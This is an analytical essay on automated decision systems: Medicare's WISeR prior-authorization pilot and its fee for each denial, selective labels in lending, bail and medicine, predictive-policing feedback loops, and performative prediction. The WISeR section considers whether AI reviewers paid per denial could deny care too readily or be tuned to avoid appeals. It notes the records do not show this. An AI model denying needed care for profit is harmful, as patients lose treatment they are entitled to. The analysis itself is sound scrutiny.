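In its request for applications, CMS argued that prior authorization had already worked elsewhere in traditional Medicare. It said the earlier programme had contributed to a fall in half-yearly spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum injections, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later, and that decisions had remained highly accurate. But that programme used Medicare's ordinary contractors, which CMS pays for the cost of their reviews, while WISeR also tests a new way of paying reviewers.

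### What a denial is worth

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the fee for each denied request:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is roughly what Medicare pays on average in that area when a patient has the treatment. The discount removes savings the company can't take credit for. It is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot. The quality multiplier is 100% if the company earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% if it earns 60% to 84%, and 90% if it earns less.

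For a treatment with a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 3%, a company earns $970 for a denial if it has a good quality score and $873 if it has the worst score. It earns nothing for an approval. If the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it, or if someone later wins an appeal, the company loses the fee, and CMS takes back any amount already paid.

In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS defends this arrangement by pointing out that companies bear the cost of every resubmission but can earn only one fee for it, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's criteria and can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

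These sanctions matter because the quality score adjusts fees by at most 10%, which is a weak deterrent to wrong denials on its own. Suppose a company receives 500 requests that fail the criteria and 500 borderline ones that meet them. If it denies only the first 500 and gets a good quality score, it earns $485,000. If it denies all 1,000 and gets the worst possible score, it earns $873,000 before any reversals. The second policy remains more profitable unless doctors and patients get about 89% of the wrong denials reversed. The cost of clinicians and resubmissions would lower that break-even point, and the fear of losing the contract might outweigh the fees.

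In the two-group example, a reversal cost six times what a standing denial saved, which made group A unprofitable to deny. In WISeR, a reversal cancels the fee but adds no fine, so a company that looked only at fees would deny both groups. Denials in group B would still be worth more on average, because the company would keep 97.5% of the fees, compared with 80% in group A. The incentive also differs from that in EviCore's risk contracts, because a WISeR company earns nothing when a doctor stops sending requests.

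The formula does not account for the care patients receive in place of a denied service. If a company denies an injection and Medicare then pays for pain medication or surgery, the company's fee stays the same. CMS said in its request for applications that it would monitor such effects.

Reliable doctors can earn an exemption if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves 90% of them. The company can't collect fees from exempt doctors, but it also avoids unpaid reviews of requests that it would nearly always approve.

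### An appeal only after treatment

When a WISeR company denies a request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. She can use Medicare's formal appeals process only after she gives the treatment anyway, bills Medicare and has the claim denied. If she expects that denial because the company found the treatment medically unnecessary, she must warn the patient in writing before treatment that Medicare may not cover it.

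So somebody has to risk paying for the treatment before anyone can appeal. A patient who can't take that risk goes without treatment and has no claim to dispute. The statistics then show a denial that nobody appealed, and the company keeps its fee. CMS's threat to take back the money after an appeal will therefore seldom apply to patients who never got the treatment, even though a wrong denial hurts them most.

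Resubmission is the more important check, because doctors can resubmit a request without first providing the treatment, and the company loses its fee if the resubmission succeeds. But after 120 days CMS treats a further request as a new one, and the company can earn another fee by denying it. If CMS calculated the overturn rate from formal appeals alone, it would leave out all the denials that companies reversed when doctors resubmitted.

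### What the released records contain

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the roughly 1,000 pages EFF published in September. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, denied more requests than it approved.

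That denial rate is high even compared with traditional Medicare's other prior authorization, which denied 22.9% of requests in 2024. But CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high rate could mean that CMS was right. It could also mean that the companies denied too readily, or that doctors hadn't yet learned what to submit, since CMS lets companies deny requests that contain technical errors. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

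PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review. Cohere may have initially denied the requests that make up the difference, in which case it reversed more than half of its initial denials. Or its software may have passed those requests to a physician without denying them.

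Ohio's early figures warrant even more caution. About a month before the launch, the state's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. An approval rate from such a period would give no information about the company's judgement or the patients.

The records contain many complaints about delay. CMS expects a decision within 72 hours, but one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. A medical provider in Ohio wrote of patients "crying in pain" while they waited. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters from a second batch of records, which EFF published in October. CMS had sent them to four of the six companies between January and March:

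- CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent doctors and patients no decision letters at all, according to CMS. The company replied that it had joined the pilot about a month late, that the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review, and that it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February.
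- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
- Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payments.

The release contained no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix as well, after finding that the company had missed the 72-hour limit.

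The payment rule doesn't explain the delays very well, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided, and late decisions lower its quality score. A rushed launch explains them better. CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and Innovaccer. The denial patterns at Virtix fit the payment incentive more closely, but CMS only questioned them in its letter and did not find that the denials were wrong.

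There is less evidence about patients. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, in which procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* cites a *Seattle Times* report of a patient who needed more than two months to overturn an incorrect denial. These cases show that some patients waited too long, but not how many of the 20,000 denials were wrong. As Hanson notes, the letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

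The records show incentives to deny, long delays and many denials, but not that any company trained a model to avoid appeals. EFF itself says important questions remain about the AI systems the companies use. Showing that a company had tuned its policy this way would require evidence of what its model was trained to optimise, or evidence that the model denied similar requests more often when they came from people unlikely to resubmit or appeal.

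### The dispute over the pilot's legality and funding

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching WISeR before the notice took effect. GAO reasoned that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from Medicare's ordinary contractors to the new companies, and that the companies' technology and pay could affect which claims Medicare approves. The Congressional Record (2026) reprints the decision.

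The health department, which includes CMS, had replied that the notice was only guidance, that participation was voluntary and that Medicare's coverage rules hadn't changed. GAO answered that the companies had volunteered but that doctors in the six states had little choice. GAO's decision concerns legal procedure. It did not find that the companies had wrongly denied care, and it said the pilot's eventual effect on coverage decisions was unclear. It also did not consider whether patients should have been asked for consent.

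Congress has so far left the pilot running. The House Appropriations Committee voted in September 2025 to ban spending on it, but the spending law of February 2026 omitted the ban, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. The committee approved another ban in June 2026, but the bill containing it stalled. In July the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal WISeR. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and Hanson notes that opponents could use the next spending bill to halt the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

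## What can a system learn about the people it turned down?

An insurer gets a second opinion on a denial when the patient appeals, but a lender usually has no such check on its rejections. It sees outcomes only for the loans it made, a problem known as selective labels (the outcomes are the "labels"). Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe the same problem in bail and hiring. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court without committing another crime. An employer never learns how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.

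Let X stand for a person's recorded features, D for the decision (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and Y for the outcome. A lender wants to know P(Y | X), the chance of repayment for any applicant with those features. A model trained on past loans instead estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance for approved applicants with those features. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such estimates apply to people whom an expert already expected to do well. The better the bank's loan officers are at spotting risks that aren't in the recorded features, the more the two probabilities differ.

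Testing the model on past loans doesn't reveal the problem, because the test data also lack outcomes for rejected applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on credit scoring, warns that testing a scorecard only on accepted applicants makes it look better than it is.

### When reweighting works

Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications from low-income people and 1,000 from high-income people. It approves 200 of the first group, of whom 40 default, and 800 of the second, of whom 40 default. The default rate among its borrowers is 8%, but low-income people make up half of the applicants and only a fifth of the borrowers. *Reweighting* corrects for this by counting each borrower 1/P(D = 1 | X) times, where P(D = 1 | X) is the chance that the bank approves someone with those features. Each low-income borrower counts five times and each high-income borrower 1.25 times, so the estimated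 default rate for all 2,000 applicants is 12.5%.

This is correct if, among applicants with the same income, the bank's choices were unrelated to who would repay. If the bank picked its 200 low-income borrowers by lottery, the 800 it rejected would default at about the same 20% rate. But if loan officers chose the 200 after interviews that aren't recorded in the data, the other 800 may be riskier. If they would have defaulted at 35%, the true rate for all applicants is 18.5%, and reweighting has missed a third of the defaults.

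Statisticians call labels *missing at random* if the recorded features explain which labels are missing, and *missing not at random* if unrecorded factors related to the outcome also affect which are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* gives the example of staff who reject an applicant because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, even though the scorecard favours approval. If the judgment isn't in the training data, a rejected applicant can have the same recorded features as an approved one.

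Unrecorded selection can make a model more lenient toward the people the bank treated badly. If a prejudiced loan officer approves only the most impressive applicants from some group, the few who get loans will repay unusually well, and a model trained on those loans will rate the whole group as safer than it is. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this "bias reversal". In the simplest version of their model, stronger human prejudice against a group leads the algorithm to favour that group more.

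That result depends on some members of the group being accepted. Reweighting does too. If the bank never approves a certain kind of applicant, P(D = 1 | X) is zero for that kind, and there are no borrowers to count more heavily. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. No record of released defendants can show how often ineligible defendants would return to court, even if it includes everything the judges knew. A model will still estimate a rate for them, but only by extrapolating from other defendants.

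A strict cut-off creates this problem on a large scale. If software approves every applicant who scores above 600 and nobody else, the score fully explains the decisions, but nobody below 600 ever gets a loan. Human discretion tends to cause the opposite problem, since loan officers sometimes approve unlikely applicants, but for reasons they don't write down.

### Why the lender corrects only its optimistic mistakes

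Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of its borrowers repay. It believes that type A applicants repay 90% of the time and type B applicants 70%, but the true rates are 70% for A and 90% for B.

The lender approves type A borrowers and rejects type B. After a few hundred loans, it sees that only about 70% of type A borrowers repay, so it corrects its estimate and stops lending to them. It never lends to type B, so it keeps its estimate that 70% of them would repay. It ends up lending to nobody, and nothing in its records shows that type B would have been profitable. Its estimates for both types were off by 20 percentage points, but it could discover only its overestimate of type A, because it sees repayment only from people it lends to.

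Suppose each repaid loan earns 0.2 units and each default costs 0.8, so the lender breaks even when 80% of loans are repaid. A hundred loans to A lose 10 units (14 earned and 24 lost), while a hundred loans to B would gain 10 (18 earned and 8 lost). But the lender expects to lose 10 on B as well, so a manager who proposed a trial of 100 loans to B would seem to be wasting money.

Whether the trial is worthwhile depends partly on how many loans the 70% estimate is based on. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies a lender that cannot tell a group's members apart and updates its belief about the group after each loan. In his setup, the chance that the true repayment rate is above 80% is about 26% after 7 repayments in 10 loans, and practically zero after 700 in 1,000. Wei proves that a lender who values future profits should be lenient at first,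 accepting an estimated rate somewhat below break-even, and become stricter as its evidence grows.

Even this lender can permanently stop lending to a creditworthy group. If it values profits now more than profits later, a run of early defaults can lower the expected benefit of further loans below their cost. Wei finds that a lender concerned only with its average profit over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of approval. He also describes work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a fixed cut-off can lead to poor later policies, while a policy that approves some people at random can learn the best rule. Such *exploration* is the direct remedy, but it costs money and affects real people, so most lenders and researchers first try to learn more from the data they already have.

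### Reject inference

Credit scorers have several ways of dealing with the missing repayment records of rejected applicants. The crudest is to treat the approved applicants as if they represented all applicants, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) calls the "known good-bad" approach. *Reject inference* tries to include the rejected applicants by estimating how they would have repaid. A bank can apply the repayment pattern among its borrowers to the people it rejected, or give more weight to borrowers who resemble those people.

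*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes the data from a 2013 reject-inference study with which it shares an author. A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default, a rate of 4.2%. If all 5,780 rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate for all applicants would be 1.7%, and if all would have defaulted, it would be 60.8%. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range requires assumptions. The 2013 study used a statistical correction for the bank's selection of applicants. The new paper reproduces that correction and concludes that the data do not identify the selection effect it is meant to remove. A bank could therefore get a precise-looking answer that came mostly from the form of the model it chose.

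The same paper cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its *recall* collapses. Recall is the share of the cases of interest, such as defaults, that the model catches. In the German data, for example, a model that predicted repayment for all 4,000 borrowers would be 95.8% accurate but catch no defaults.

Some lenders use rejected applicants to check a model, not to train it. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia that was built on approved applicants and then applied to 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 of them high risk, 8 medium and none low. These ratings largely matched the underwriters' decisions, which the paper treats as evidence that the rejections had been "grounded in genuine credit risk indicators". But none of the 264 received a loan, so the result can't show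 that either the scorecard or the underwriters were right. The lender in the previous example would also find that its model's predictions matched its decision to reject type B.

A more cautious method is to state how different the rejected applicants might be and check which conclusions still hold. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how much default rates can differ between accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features. Suppose half of the applicants with certain features got loans, and 4% of those borrowers defaulted. If between 4% and 12% of the other half would have defaulted, the rate for the whole group is between 4% and 8%. The limits might come from a *proxy outcome*, such as whether rejected applicants defaulted on other credit.

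Rambachan and colleagues applied this method to personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Changing the assumed limits on the effect of unrecorded factors considerably changed which applicants were predicted to be low or high risk. An analysis that ignored those factors suggested that the bank's existing score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. Researchers can calculate how strong the unrecorded factors would have to be for that difference to disappear. They must still judge whether factors that strong are plausible, but other people can see and dispute that judgement.

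### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge might have released a defendant whom a strict judge jailed, so the lenient judge's records contain outcomes missing from the strict judge's. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this difference in a method called *contraction*.

Suppose two judges each get 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 reoffend. The strict judge releases 50, of whom 6 reoffend. An algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 80 released defendants by risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest 30, which leaves 50, as many as the strict judge released. If 4 of those 50 reoffended, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. These outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 80. Chen and colleagues report that Kleinberg and colleagues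 (2018) and Lakkaraju's team used this method and found that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

The method can only test an algorithm that starts with the defendants the lenient judge released and jails some of them. If that judge jailed 20 of 100 defendants, the method can't test a policy that releases 90, or one that releases any of those 20 and jails someone else instead. Mathioudakis adds in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* that the data must include judges at the release rate being tested. The comparison is also unfair if the court deliberately sends dangerous defendants to the strict judge.

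Chen and colleagues ask what the same kind of data can show about all defendants. In the example, at least 16 of every 100 would reoffend if every judge released everyone, because that many reoffended after the lenient judge released them. The number could be as high as 36 if all 20 of the people she jailed would also have reoffended. The strict judge's records alone give a wider range, from 6 to 56.

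To get a single number, a researcher can divide the extra reoffenders by the extra releases:

(16 − 6) / (80 − 50) = 33%

This is the reoffending rate among the additional people the lenient judge released, assuming she would also have released everyone the strict judge did. Chen and colleagues show that it applies to all defendants only if the unrecorded factors that make the choice of judge matter more for some defendants are unrelated to their risk of reoffending. If it did apply to everyone here, about 17 of the 20 people the lenient judge jailed would have reoffended. That may be true, but the release records can't confirm it. Chen and colleagues consider such assumptions too strong for many uses and also develop a way to train models using only the range.

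The comparison is harder to make in lending. A bank that assigns applications to loan officers at random could use it, but a bank whose software applies one cut-off to everybody has no lenient officers to compare with strict ones. Automating the decision makes it more consistent, which removes the disagreement between officers that the method relies on.

### Filling the gaps with experts' or the model's own guesses

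De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from cases where experts agree instead. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is known for every case. Where the predicted chance of a positive decision is below a small threshold, they treat the experts' implied prediction as the true outcome. They then combine these cases with the observed outcomes and reweight the rest.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on 83,311 referrals of 47,305 children to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Staff decided which calls to investigate, and the outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Adding the experts' judgement made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because staff rejected few types of call consistently enough to pass the 5% threshold. It helped a great deal in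 a partly simulated version, in which the researchers had made the confident rejections correct by design.

The method works when the experts are right, but checking whether they are would require the missing outcomes. If every loan officer rejects type B applicants, the method labels them all as defaulters, and if the officers are wrong, their mistake becomes part of the training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that consistency among experts can reflect shared misconceptions or bias. Experience doesn't rule out systematic mistakes. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, in Courthouse News, reports an estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make them when predicting defendants' misconduct.

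Hospitals often fill the gaps with a cruder assumption, that untested patients are healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens when doctors test some groups less than others. They cite evidence that doctors test women too rarely for heart disease. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women with certain symptoms are ill, but doctors test 60% of the men and 20% of the women. If the tests are accurate and doctors can't tell beforehand which of these patients are ill, the records will show illness in 12% of the men and 4% of the women. A model trained on those records would rate the women as a third as likely as the men to be ill and might recommend even fewer tests for them.

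Chang and Wiens replace the assumed label of "healthy" for each untested patient with a *pseudo-label*, the model's estimate of the chance that the patient is ill. They train a first model on tested patients, use it to fill in the missing labels, retrain on everyone and repeat. In each round, they also require the model to fit the rule that the chance of a recorded illness equals the chance of illness times the chance of a test. In the example, 4% divided by 20% and 12% divided by 60% both give a 20% chance of illness.

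Their method reduced the performance gap between groups in simulations and in a sepsis task based on real hospital data, while ranking patients by risk about as well as other methods. Since nobody knows the true state of untested patients, they had to simulate part of the data to check the method. The method assumes that the recorded features capture everything relevant to the illness. When patients have no chance of being tested, retraining leaves the first guess about them unchanged, so they are in the same position as applicants of type B.

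### Patrols and the crime they find

Police departments that use predictive policing software face a similar problem with places instead of people. The software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers mostly discover crime where they patrol, and their discoveries become the next day's data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

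An urn holds red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B, in proportion to each neighbourhood's recorded crime. Each day a police department with one officer draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. The department adds another ball of that colour only if the officer discovers a crime there.

Suppose first that both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The department could end up sending the officer to A on 80% of days and have records that appear to justify it.

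Now suppose that an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match crime, which would put the officer in B about 52.4% of the time. If the urn is evenly split, the next ball added is black with a probability of 52.4%, so B's share tends to rise. But at 90% black, the probability that the next ball is black is

(0.9 × 0.11) / (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 90.8%

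This is again above the current share. The same is true of any mixture, so B's share keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that it reaches 100% of patrols in the limit, even though the neighbourhoods' crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

Their correction discards some discoveries from the places that officers visit most. Suppose neighbourhoods A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, and an officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other neighbourhood, so it keeps 10% of those from A and 90% from B. That leaves about nine from each, which reflects the equal crime rates. The department can do this without changing the software, because the correction only filters the data going in.

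The filter is a form of reweighting and has the same weakness. It works in the urn model because the officer always has some chance of visiting either neighbourhood. If the software sends patrols only to the places with the highest predictions, the filter may have no discoveries from other places to keep.

### Crimes that residents report

Residents also report crimes, and in the urn model those reports arrive regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues find that reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. In the example with crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the correct share of patrols for B is 52.4%. Their formula gives B 100% from discoveries alone and 53.6% when reports and discoveries have equal weight. The remaining error is small because the crime rates are close, and it grows as they move apart, which is when a department has most to gain from knowing where crime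 is.

These results assume that reports and discoveries both reflect the true crime rate. Residents who distrust the police may report less, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their correction might then fail. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevented crime in B, officers would discover less there, which would slow the drift.

### A simulation of Oakland and a study of Los Angeles

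The best-known evidence on this loop comes from a simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

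That result reflects bias in the original records and would occur without a feedback loop. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac increased the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes back into it. The algorithm's predictions for those places then rose increasingly far above its predictions for the rest of the city. The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size depends on the assumed 20%.

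Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data in their urn model. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, which had 609, with a randomly chosen area, which had 7. Estimated drug crimes per day were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. When the model used only discovered crimes, it sent all patrols to the first area. With the correction, patrols settled close to the right share. In simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the true rates but were still noisy.

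PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (reported in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland figures as a forecast of what PredPol's customers would see. People are more likely to report a stolen car than a drug sale, so a system that predicts car theft should depend less on what patrols discover, though it would still depend on which victims call the police.

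There is little evidence from real patrols. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), a team that included PredPol's founders, studied arrests in Los Angeles. The Markup (2021) reports that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts predicted the crime hot spots. This suggests that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts did. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop because, as Lum and Isaac note, human analysts often work from the same police records, and both methods could repeat the same distortion. A direct test would track where the software sent patrols over many months and compare those places with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police, such as a local survey of victims.

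## Does repeated retraining settle down?

In the urn model of predictive policing, retraining settled down, but a one-point difference in crime rates sent every patrol to one neighbourhood. An organisation that keeps retraining a model on data the model helped to produce therefore needs to know whether the model will stop changing and, if so, how good it will be. Perdomo and colleagues gave these questions a general mathematical form in 2020.

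Let θ (theta) be the adjustable numbers in a model, such as the weight that a credit score puts on income. When a lender deploys the model, some people apply, and some of those who borrow default. D(θ) is the distribution of the resulting cases, each with its features and its outcome. The function D, which gives this distribution for each possible model, is called the *distribution map*. The lender doesn't know this map in advance and can observe D(θ) only for models it has deployed.

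A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a case Z. A common choice is the squared difference between the predicted chance of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here E means the average over all such cases. The model appears in this formula twice, in the loss and in the data, but retraining changes it only in the loss. If the lender has deployed θₜ, retraining chooses the next model, θₜ₊₁, to minimize the average loss on D(θₜ), as though the data would stay the same after θₜ₊₁ is deployed.

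A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it produces. A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk that the lender could deploy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that stability is easy to check by collecting current data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it does better than the old one. The optimum is much harder to recognise, because the data from one model generally don't show how another would perform once deployed.

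### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each flip comes with a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. When X = 1, the model predicts heads with a chance of 0.5 + θ, and the true chance is

0.5 + μ + εθ

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence on the coin. When X = −1, the signs reverse, so we need only follow the case X = 1. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and the first model has θ = 0. The coin then lands heads 70% of the time, so retraining sets θ to 0.2. That raises the chance of heads to 74%, and the next retraining sets θ to 0.24.

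| θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable point) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimum) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ stops changing when it reaches μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.25. At that value, the model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that this kind of self-consistent public forecast is possible.

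The optimum is at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333, where the model predicts 83.3% for an event whose chance is 76.7%. Its risk is lower than the stable point's even though its prediction is wrong. If the true chance of heads is p, the expected squared loss is p(1 − p), which comes from the coin's randomness, plus the squared error in the predicted chance. These terms are 0.1875 and 0 at the stable point, and 0.1789 and 0.0044 at the optimum. Exaggerating the chance of heads makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

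An organisation that started at the optimum, θ = 0.333, would move away from it by retraining. The best fit to the data from that model is θ = 0.267, which would cut the loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789 if the coin stayed as it was. But deploying the new model lowers the chance of heads to 75.3% and raises the loss to 0.1860. Each later round would also reduce the loss on the old data but increase it after deployment, until θ reached 0.25.

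With a self-negating coin, predicting heads makes heads less likely. If ε is −0.2, retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664. The predictions alternate between too high and too low, but they still settle at about 0.167.

### The convergence theorem

In the original example, the model's distance from the stable point falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, so each round removes 80% of what remains. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining always converges in this way:

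distance after retraining ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance before

If ε is less than γ/β, the factor is below 1, and retraining leads to a single stable point from any starting model.

The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions of their data differ by at most ε times that distance. If each distribution were a heap of earth, the difference between them would be the smallest average distance the earth has to move to turn one heap into the other. For the coin, raising θ by 0.1 changes the result of 2% of flips, so ε is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

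Each case pulls the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the loss on that case, and the *smoothness* β is the most this pull can change when the case changes by one unit. *Strong convexity* is measured by γ. If the loss forms a steep bowl, γ is large and a small change in the data barely moves the lowest point, but if the bowl is nearly flat at the bottom, the same change can move that point a long way. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, the same as the rate in the example.

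The proof compares two models, A and B, that are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the average pull on any given model differs between the two datasets by at most βεd. Retraining on A's data gives A′, and retraining on B's data gives B′. On B's data the pulls on B′ cancel out, because B′ is the best model there. On A's data they may not cancel, but the remaining pull is at most βεd. Strong convexity implies that at a distance r from the best model, the pull is at least γr. If r is the distance between B′ and A′, then γr ≤ βεd, so

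r ≤ (εβ/γ)d

Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together when the factor is below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then leaves exactly one model unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to that model from any starting model.

The factor also determines how long retraining takes to settle. At 0.2, two rounds remove 96% of the distance, but at 0.9, it takes 22 rounds to remove 90%, or 22 years for a lender that retrains annually. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no better general guarantee is possible for ordinary retraining, by constructing a case that converges no faster than the theorem's bound.

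Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable point is at most 2Lε/γ away from the optimum, where L is the most the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. The two are therefore close when the response is weak. Without a limit on the response, a stable point can even have the highest performative risk of any model.

### When retraining never settles

If every driver avoids a road when the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more and takes it otherwise, no forecast can be correct. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining also fails to settle under this kind of response. A model trained on outcomes of 1 (a jam) predicts 1, so drivers avoid the road and the outcomes become 0. Retrained on those outcomes, the model predicts 0, drivers return, and the predictions alternate forever. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared loss of 0.25, compared with 1 for either prediction that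 retraining produces.

The sudden jump at 0.5 causes this failure, but retraining can also fail when people respond gradually. In another of their examples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ, and the loss is βyθ. The model θ = 0 is stable. But if θ starts anywhere above 0, the outcome is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That model makes the outcome negative, so the next model is θ = 1. The model keeps jumping between −1 and 1 however small ε is, because the loss is linear in θ and has no curvature to limit how far the model moves. Removing any one of the theorem's conditions allows failures like these.

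Decision policies often use cut-offs, so two people with almost the same score can get quite different treatment. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. If scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few people across the threshold, and the data as a whole, D(θ), changes gradually. A sudden jump in D(θ) is more likely when a crude scoring system gives thousands of people the same score, since a slight change in the model could then reverse the decision for all of them.

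### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a public credit dataset. They trained a logistic regression model on ten features of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. They assumed that applicants could change three of these features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they held. Each applicant changed each of the three by ε times its weight in the model, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. These changes did not affect whether the applicant defaulted.

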